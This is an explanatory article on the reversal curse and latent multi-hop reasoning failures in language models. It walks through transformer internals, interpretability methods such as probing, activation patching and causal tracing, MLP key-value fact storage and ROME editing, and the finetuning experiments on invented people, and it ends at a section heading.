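# The reversal curse and latent multi-hop reasoning failures: what happens inside the model

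## Two failures to use stored facts, and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. During training it also learns many facts about the world, but it cannot always use them. The reversal curse and the failure of latent multi-hop reasoning are two well-studied cases in which a model appears to have the facts but misses an answer that follows directly from them.

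The *reversal curse* is the failure of a model trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") to retrieve it in the other ("B is A"). Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named it in *The Reversal Curse*, which also gives the standard example. When asked for Tom Cruise's mother, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly gives Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it fails to give Tom Cruise. Presumably most of the text it learned from starts with the famous son. If so, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is the *forward fact*, with Tom Cruise as its *source* and Mary Lee Pfeiffer as its *target*, and the question about her son is the *reverse query*. Outsiders do not know what GPT-4's training text contained, so the example only illustrates the effect. The controlled evidence comes from models that the same researchers trained on facts about invented people. They count a failure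 as complete only when the model, given the target, assigns the correct source no higher a probability than a random name.

A *two-hop question* needs two facts joined by an entity that the question doesn't name. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in *Hopping Too Late*. The first fact is that John Lennon performed the song *Imagine*, and the second is that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. In the failure studied here, a model correctly completes both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but gets the two-hop question wrong. Often the same model succeeds if it first writes down that the performer is John Lennon. Such written intermediate steps are called a *chain of thought*, while in *latent reasoning* the model reaches the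 answer inside the network without writing out any steps.

Researchers care about the reversal curse because it is evidence about whether a model connects the facts it learns or stores them as separate sentences. The two-hop failure is evidence about how much reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Both failures concern facts that the model has to supply from its *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Each time a model runs, it can draw only on its weights and the text of the prompt (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), and a fact can be in either.

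The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that models such as GPT-4 can infer the reverse if the prompt states "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and then asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. So the model can infer "B is A" from "A is B". When the fact is in the prompt, the model only has to find the right name and copy it, but otherwise it has to retrieve "Tom Cruise" from its weights, given only the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

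A chain of thought helps with two-hop questions for a similar reason. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the second hop is an ordinary question about a named person, and the model no longer needs to carry the first answer to the second recall in its internal state.

### One forward pass

Nearly all the models in this literature are *decoder-only transformers*. They first cut the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft and colleagues. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, or hidden state, at the token's position. A stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B, revises it by addition. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive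 Language Models*, write the update, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its MLP adds.

*Attention* is the only part of the network that copies information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head compares a vector computed there (the query) with a vector computed at each position it may read from (the key). It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors (the values). The *MLP layer* works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, usually producing a much larger vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number,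 and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ converts the hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, x_i^{L})$$

The model does this at every position, so it predicts a next token after each token of the prompt. When it generates text, it uses only the prediction at the final position. It then adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation.

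The *causal mask* restricts attention so that each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Before the softmax, the mask adds minus infinity to the match score between a position and every later position, which makes those attention weights zero.

Information thus moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the state at "performer" cannot contain anything about the song, because the title comes later. The model can first identify the performer as John Lennon at the last token of "Imagine". It produces its answer at the final token, "is", so that result has to reach the final token unless the model works it out again there.

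Information also moves only upward through the layers. Suppose the state at "Imagine" comes to encode Lennon at layer 20 of 32. Only the twelve layers above can then retrieve his wife's name. If the weights that store the marriage are all in layer 8, the model can't use them for this step, because the output of layer 20 reaches only higher layers, at any position in the text. The information can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token, which enters the next run at the bottom.

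*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, treats this fixed depth as the main bottleneck for latent reasoning. It cites a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems whose required computation grows with the input. A two-hop question needs only two steps, whatever its length, and every model in these studies has enough layers for that. Whether a model answers correctly depends on whether the right facts are in high enough layers when the second step begins.

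Training uses the same forward pass. The model receives a piece of text, and at each position the *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

A token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. Each term in the loss scores a token given only the text to its left.

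### Reading a hidden state

To find where a model goes wrong on a two-hop question, a researcher has to find out what its hidden states contain. For example, the researcher might check whether the state at the last token of "Imagine" already encodes John Lennon at an intermediate layer. Several methods try to decode this information from the vector.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. For example, a researcher could collect the states at many song titles, label each with the song's performer, fit a single matrix that predicts the label from the state, and test it on songs left out of the fitting. If the probe predicts Lennon for "Imagine", the state contains information that points to Lennon. However, *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's objection that a probe may rely on something that merely correlates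 with the label in its training set, which here could be the sound of early-1970s British titles. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend training a second probe on random labels as a control. Only the margin by which the real probe outperforms this control supports its result. A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

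The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a middle-layer state, as if that layer were the last, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works because every layer adds to the same running vector, so the matrix can often decode a state before the final layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. For the Lennon question, the lens has two weaknesses. It does poorly in early layers, and it treats a state as a prediction of the next token. The token after "Imagine" is "is", so a state could well encode Lennon without any part of his name appearing near the top of the list.

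*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name that uses the model itself to interpret its internal states. The researcher runs the two-hop prompt and saves the state at "Imagine". A second prompt lists a few entities (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung), each followed by a short description, and ends in a placeholder "x". While the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces the state at "x" with the saved one, then lets the model continue the text. If it starts to describe John Lennon, the saved state encoded him in a form the model could put into words.

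The method can show how a model identifies an entity over successive layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. The state after the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom". By layer 5 the output described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself. A logit lens or a probe with a fixed list of answers would not have shown these stages as clearly.

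They also compared Patchscopes with linear probes on twelve tasks, such as recovering a company's chief executive from the state at the company's name. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six, with no training data. On chief executives, it reached 47.8 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for the probe. However, the scoring favored Patchscopes, which counted as correct if the answer appeared within twenty generated tokens for any choice of the layer that received the state, while the probe's single prediction had to be right. Half the tasks also had fewer than forty examples for fitting and testing a probe.

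Patchscopes has a subtler problem, which its inventors acknowledge. The layers above the insertion point keep computing and can add information. A state that encodes only the song *Imagine* might yield "a song by John Lennon" because those layers retrieved the performer during the inspection run. The method does guarantee that nothing else from the original prompt enters that run. Barez and colleagues add that an inserted vector may be unlike anything the model normally receives at that point, so the read-out can distort or lose some of the vector's information.

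### From decodable to used

If all three methods find Lennon at "Imagine", he is *decodable* there, but the model may not *use* that information to reach Yoko Ono. Later layers may never read that part of the vector, or may read it only when it arrives in a different form, and the answer may come by another route, such as a direct association between the song and Ono. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that decoding information with a probe doesn't show that later layers use it. This matters in practice for two-hop questions because, in one case, transformers trained from scratch failed at the second hop even though the bridge entity was decodable.

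Finding out what a model uses requires changing something inside it and observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines *activation patching* as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The experiment takes three passes. The first runs "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and saves the hidden states. The second runs the same prompt with "Halo" as the song, for which the right answer is Beyoncé's husband, Jay-Z. The third repeats the "Halo" prompt but replaces the state at "Halo" in one layer with the saved state at "Imagine". If the answer changes to Yoko Ono, that single vector was enough to change the result. In the Eiffel Tower example, inserting the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris", even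 though the logit lens had ranked "France" first.

A successful patch does not show what information the vector contains. In the lowest layers, the state at "Imagine" encodes little more than the song title. Transplanting it should also produce Yoko Ono, because the layers above can derive the answer from the new title. That result would show that the song's identity passes through that point, but not that the state represents Lennon. Researchers can narrow the claim by combining patching with a probe. They replace only the component of the "Halo" state that lies along the directions the probe associates with the performer. A shift towards Yoko Ono then ties the effect to that component.

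The opposite experiment removes information. In *amnesic probing*, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher takes a probe's direction $w$ and subtracts from the hidden state $h$ whatever lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the model fails after the subtraction where it used to succeed, it was relying on the information removed, provided that the subtraction did not damage other information. An unchanged result is only weak evidence that the model did not use that information, since it may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another path.

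*Attention knockout* tests a connection between two positions by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity in a band of layers, so that one can no longer read from the other. The causal mask uses the same mechanism. Geva and colleagues stress that knockout shows where critical information travels, whereas patching a state tests what is located at a point. In the running example, a researcher could stop the final "is" from reading "Imagine" in, say, layers 10 to 16. If the model then no longer answers "Yoko Ono", information necessary for that answer moved between the two positions in those layers. The band has to be several layers wide because the transfer is usually spread out; Biran and colleagues blocked seven layers at a time. Knockout cuts only the direct connection. The final token keeps whatever it already read in lower layers, and in a longer prompt the tokens in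 between can pass the information along.

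## How a single fact is stored and recalled

To complete "Tom Cruise's mother is", a model has to use the name in the prompt to recall one that isn't there. Researchers have traced this step through the network in some detail, mostly in a few open models released between 2019 and 2023. They disagree about how precisely a fact can be located in the network, but the mechanisms they describe all run in one direction, from the entity in the prompt to the entity in the answer.

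### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and most accounts place the stored facts there. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the standard description of how such a layer could act as storage. Leaving out constant terms, they write its output as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

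Here $x$ is the state that enters the layer, and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each $k_i$ comes from the layer's first matrix and is called a *key*. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the state matches the key. Each $v_i$ comes from the second matrix and is the key's *value*, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike those in attention, which the model computes for each prompt.

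Geva and her coauthors studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in every MLP layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that matched it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

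The researchers read the values by multiplying them by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with hidden states. They then checked whether each value's top token was the word that came next in the passage that best matched its key. This almost never happened in the lowest ten layers, but the rate rose to 3.5 percent in the layers above, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance.

That is far above chance, but most values still did not yield a readable prediction. A single pair is also unlikely to store a fact by itself, because a typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's pairs. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top token in the layer's combined output was not the top token for any of its individual values.

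### One stored pair, read in both directions

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use a variant of this idea that makes the direction of storage easy to see. They treat the second matrix of an MLP layer as a *linear associative memory*, a model of memory from the 1970s. The key is now the whole vector of activations inside the layer, after the nonlinearity, and the value is the vector that the layer should output in response. A matrix $W$ stores a set of pairs if $W k_i \approx v_i$ for each of them. With the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, the best fit is $W = VK^{+}$, where $K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$. If the keys have length one and are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero, this simplifies to

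$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Consider a memory that holds one pair. Let $a = (1,0,0,0)$ stand for Tom Cruise and $b = (0,1,0,0)$ for Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Storing "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives

$$W = b\,a^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the two possible lookups are

$$W a = b\,(a^{\top} a) = b, \qquad W b = b\,(a^{\top} b) = 0.$$

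Multiplying $W$ by the vector for Tom Cruise gives his mother's vector. Multiplying it by hers gives zero, so the layer adds nothing to the residual stream. The matrix contains enough information to recover his vector from hers, since $W^{\top} b = a$, but a forward pass multiplies only by $W$. Training uses $W^{\top}$ to carry error signals back through the network, not to look up facts. To answer the reverse query from this matrix, the model would need a second term, $a\,b^{\top}$, that stores the same fact as a mapping from the mother's vector to her son's.

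One matrix can store many pairs. Suppose $W$ also maps another actor $c$ to his mother $d$, so that $W = b\,a^{\top} + d\,c^{\top}$. If $a$ and $c$ are orthogonal, $Wa$ is still exactly $b$. If their dot product is 0.1, $Wa$ is $b + 0.1d$, which is mostly the right answer. Large models can hold many nearly orthogonal keys because, in 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size.

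*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) relies on the same property in a simplified transformer where a single matrix replaces the MLP. That matrix stores how likely each token $u$ is to follow each token $v$:

$$W_F = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^{\top}$$

The vector $w_E(v)$ represents $v$ as an input, and $w_U(u)$ represents $u$ as an output. Multiplying the matrix by $w_E(v)$ gives approximately the log-probability of each token that could follow $v$. An entry about what follows $v$ contains no information about what came before $v$.

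In a real MLP layer, unlike in the Tom Cruise example, the key usually has four times as many numbers as the value, so the model cannot multiply $W$ by $b$. Instead, the layer's first matrix turns the state at "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into a new key, which retrieves her son only if training has stored him under it.

Training also produces outer products. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value system over its training examples. The layer's final weights equal its starting weights plus a sum of outer products, one for each input the layer received during training. In each product, the input is the key and a scaled error signal is the value.

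### Causal tracing

The algebra shows how an MLP layer could store a fact. To test whether MLP layers do this in a trained model, Meng and colleagues developed *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a prompt with noise instead of replacing it with another subject. In the literature on recall, the subject is the entity named in the prompt, and the answer is called the *attribute* or object.

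Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The researchers add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", with a spread three times that of ordinary input vectors, and the model usually loses the answer. They then repeat the noisy run but restore a single hidden state saved from a normal one. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that state contributes:

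$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noisy, one state restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

They applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This strong effect was a new finding, while the strong effect of states just before the answer was expected.

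Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention contributions. The researchers then restored a state at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring one in a higher layer worked about as well as before. The answer therefore depends on what the middle MLP layers do to the name. Meng and colleagues propose that these layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

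### Editing a fact with ROME

If the middle MLP layers are associative memories, a researcher should be able to change a fact by changing one stored pair. *Rank-One Model Editing*, or ROME, does this in three steps. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, it first needs a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues run the name after 50 short random texts and average the activations inside the chosen MLP layer at the name's last token. Next, they search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. Finally, they insert the pair with

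$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

where $C = KK^{\top}$ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. For keys of length one and $C$ equal to the identity matrix, the added term is $(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}$. It subtracts what the matrix currently returns for the Space Needle and puts the new value in its place. The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the damage to other entries when keys overlap.

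"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduces ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights. It tests the method on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that models initially consider unlikely. An edit counts as successful if the model then gives the new, false object a higher probability than the true one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on essentially all the edited statements and on 96.4 percent of their paraphrases. The model still preferred the true object for 75.4 percent of similar subjects that should not have changed, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also succeeded on the edited statements, but the model then preferred the true object for only 40.4 percent of the similar subjects.

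The effect extends beyond the edited sentence. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as working with "a fellow physician" and credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics, close to what it had said before the edit.

These edits work in one direction only. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This follows from the formula, in which the edit adds a single outer product with the Space Needle's key on its input side. A prompt about Seattle produces a different key, so the new term contributes almost nothing.

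It is less clear how much this reveals about facts learned in ordinary training, because ROME writes a forward entry by design. The survival of the old reverse fact is more informative. If the model had read both orders from one entry, overwriting that entry should have disturbed both. However, this inference assumes that ROME overwrites the entry. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) cites 2022 work by Thibodeau suggesting that ROME may only introduce a "loud" fact. If the old fact is still in place and the new one outweighs it, the survival of the reverse fact is weak evidence of how the model first stored it. Experiments that train models on new facts provide better evidence.

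### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing identifies states that matter but does not explain how the model selects one fact about a subject from all the others it has stored. Geva and colleagues studied this question in 2023. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

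In the first step, early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the state at the subject's last token. To measure this, the researchers decoded the state with the logit lens and calculated the share of its top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. By the upper layers, the share was close to half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The average of the subject's raw input vectors gave a share of only about 4 percent in GPT-2 XL, so most of the information had to come from the layers. Setting the MLP outputs to zero in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

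Because of the causal mask, the model retrieves these facts at "Music" without any information about which one completes the prompt. The measurement is rough, though, because it counts related words without checking whether the state encodes true statements about the subject.

The second step carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final position. The researchers blocked the final position from attending to tokens outside the subject, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five at a time in GPT-J. The largest drop in the answer's probability was 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject's tokens had the strongest effect in higher layers, where it lowered the probability by up to 60 percent. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the information about the subject does. The researchers found the same order when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

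In the third step, attention heads at the final position extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject. For 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one layer's attention output had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP outputs. The attention figure fell to 30.2 percent when the final position could not attend to the subject. The heads do more than copy the most prominent token, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state at the point of extraction. Extraction also depends on the enrichment, since it fell by up to half when the researchers gave the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's state.

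### What the attention heads store

Geva and colleagues found that attention heads, like MLP layers, store some facts. When a head copies information from one position to another, it multiplies the state it reads by two fixed matrices, whose product is a linear map much like the associative memory above. The researchers translated these maps into token space to see which output tokens a head promotes for each input token. In 30.2 percent of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's map had the answer among its top ten outputs for a token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, these subject-answer associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and the most frequently used heads encoded hundreds of them.

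Chughtai and colleagues estimated how much individual attention heads raise or lower the final score of any token, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. To do this, they applied the logit lens to each head's output instead of only to whole states. They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it read.

For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", researchers found four kinds of contribution. Some attention heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from the relation and promote countries in general, including "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is. A third group reads from both the subject and the relation. The MLP layers at the final position also promote countries in general. All four promote "Italy", so it gets the highest total even though many of the components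 could not have identified it alone.

This finding complicates the third step of the recall account, in which the relation works as a query that picks out the right attribute. Some of the heads that read the subject extract the same attribute whatever the prompt asks for. One still raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", but the model answers correctly because other components raise the scores of country names more. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens.

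They also connect their results to the reversal curse. The route they found starts with enrichment at A's tokens and ends with a head that reads A and outputs B, and both parts work only from A to B. Training on "A is B" would strengthen this route without creating one from B to A. They describe this evidence as indirect and suggestive because they trained no models on new facts.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula can summarize everything between the enriched subject and the answer. For a relation $r$, such as "plays the instrument", they approximate that whole computation by

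$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta\, W_r\, s + b_r$$

where $s$ is the subject's state in a middle layer and the output is an estimate of the final-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. To obtain $W_r$, they measure how small changes in $s$ change that final state and average the results over eight examples. The number $\beta$ corrects for a systematic underestimate of the size of the change.

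The test covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. In 48 percent of the relations, the formula recovered the right object for most subjects. It failed for others, such as a company's chief executive, even on examples that GPT-J answered correctly. So the map from the enriched subject to the answer is nearly linear for some relations, while others require a more complicated computation.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps backward. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To make it answer "guitar", they computed how the state for Miles Davis would have to change:

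$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Here $o$ and $o'$ are the final-layer states for "trumpet" and "guitar". In practice they used an approximate inverse, because the exact one is numerically unstable. They had to compute it outside the model, because the model has no component that applies it. Even with the inverse, a model could not name Miles Davis from "trumpet" alone, since the forward map sends many musicians to the same instrument.

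The roles of MLP layers and attention may depend on the model family. The interventions in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) again pointed to early MLP layers in GPT-style models. In models based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, factual associations were more concentrated in attention. Most numbers in this literature come from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia, so the exact layers and proportions may not apply to other models.

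Heads can also change roles while a model trains. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, and compared the snapshots with the finished model. The number of heads that took part in recall grew from 113 to 423. Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed most. The sets of these heads in the last snapshot and the finished model had an overlap of only 0.2, where 1 means identical. The MLP layers were more stable, so their role in storage may be more lasting, while the heads that retrieve a given fact can change even after the model has learned it.

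### How precisely a fact can be located

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their tracing results because, on average, edits worked best at about the same token and layers where tracing had found the strongest effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this match also holds for individual facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect in several layers and then edited the fact in the same layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

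The strength of a fact's tracing effect in a layer barely predicts how well an edit to that layer works. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default layer, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. If edits worked by reaching the place where the model stores a fact, facts with a stronger tracing effect in a layer should be easier to edit there.

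This result may partly reflect how easily ROME edits succeed. The average score was above 96 percent in every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task that closely matches causal tracing, in which the edit must restore the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. On this task, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

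Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to find where information about a fact is present during a run. They object to concluding from a successful edit in a layer that the model stored the fact there. In a comment on Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), *Fact Finding*, Nanda explains why this inference fails. An edit can leave the old fact in place and add something in another layer that cancels it and supplies a new answer. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition in any of many places can change the output.

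The *Fact Finding* project tried to understand storage at the level of individual neurons by studying a narrow task, recalling which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. In Pythia 2.8B, the overall process resembled the three-step account. The first two attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a state from which a linear map can extract the sport, and a few later heads move that information to the final position.

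Nanda and colleagues could not explain how those five MLP layers perform the lookup. Their experiments ruled out the simplest hypothesis, that a neuron detects "Michael" together with "Jordan" and directly outputs every fact the model has stored about him. They could not assign the lookup to particular neurons or to one layer. Nanda reports that the layers build on one another's output, so breaking the connections between them disrupts recall. This dependence between layers fits poorly with the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any one of the middle MLP layers could equally well hold a given fact.

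Nanda and colleagues suspect there may be little more structure to find. A network can memorize unrelated facts without meaningful intermediate steps between a name and a sport. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table that assigns a vector to a whole name, much as the input table does for a single token. On this view, the sum of outer products correctly describes the memory's inputs and outputs, but researchers should not expect to find a separate, readable entry for Michael Jordan in the weights.

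### Building a memory on purpose

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues construct an MLP that stores a given set of facts. They define the facts as a function that assigns each key vector a value vector, then choose the MLP's weights so that it computes that function. The first part of the MLP compresses each key into a short code, and the second expands the code into the right value. Storing $F$ facts takes on the order of $F \log F$ parameters, which is the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. The logarithm arises because picking one of $F$ possible values takes about $\log_2 F$ bits, or 20 bits for a million values. According to earlier studies they cite, trained language models store facts at this rate too.

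The number of facts an MLP can store also depends on how well separated the value vectors are. A single measure of that separation predicted the capacity of both constructed and trained MLPs with an $R^2$ above 0.97. In another test, one-layer transformers that used the constructed MLPs reached more than 99 percent recall on an artificial task.

They reached that level only after the researchers removed the residual connections, which would have let information bypass the MLP, and fixed two of the attention matrices so that attention could not store the facts itself. The experiment therefore shows that an MLP can store all the facts by itself, but not that ordinary models keep their facts in one place. With trained MLPs in the same kind of transformer, the researchers could also replace one set of facts with another by swapping the whole MLP, without retraining the rest of the model.

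The construction also shows that having the information in a set of facts is different from being able to use it. If every key has a different value, a person with a list of the pairs could look up either the value for a key or the key for a value, without storing anything more. An MLP built to compute values from keys would need additional weights to compute keys from values.

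## What the reversal experiments showed

If a model stores a fact as a mapping from one entity to another, training on the fact in one order should not teach it to answer the reverse query. Berglund and colleagues tested this by *finetuning* (training a finished model further on a small set of new texts). The texts described invented people, so the researchers controlled the order in which the model read each fact.

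### Invented people

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random. One pairing made Daphne Barrington the director of "A Journey Through Time", a virtual reality work. Thirty facts appeared only with the name first, and another thirty only with the description first. A further thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers included 30 paraphrases of each fact for each order used, making 3,600 short training documents in total.

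The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, learned the facts in the order they appeared in training. For description-first facts, it produced the right name on 96.7 percent of new prompts containing the description. For name-first facts, it produced the right description on 50.0 percent of prompts containing the name. This figure was lower partly because the scoring required an exact match and descriptions are longer than names. When the prompts reversed the training order, accuracy fell to 0.1 percent for description-first facts and 0.0 percent for name-first facts.

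A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something if the description made the right name more probable without making it the most probable. To test this, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, in four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven of them the random name scored slightly higher. Thirty pairs per run are too few to rule out a very small effect.

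The researchers tried to eliminate the failure by varying the training settings, switching to Llama-7B and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents, but reverse accuracy stayed at chance level or below. They also trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models followed more than 80 percent of the instructions that gave the question before the answer, but less than 7 percent of those that gave the answer first.

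Other groups have repeated the main result. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, finetuned two Llama models on the same name-first facts. The models scored 67 and 59 percent in the trained direction and zero on 300 reverse prompts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, finetuned Google's 2025 model Gemma-3 4B with ordinary next-token training and found reverse accuracy near zero, even though many other facts in the training data appeared in both directions.

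### Real parents and newer models

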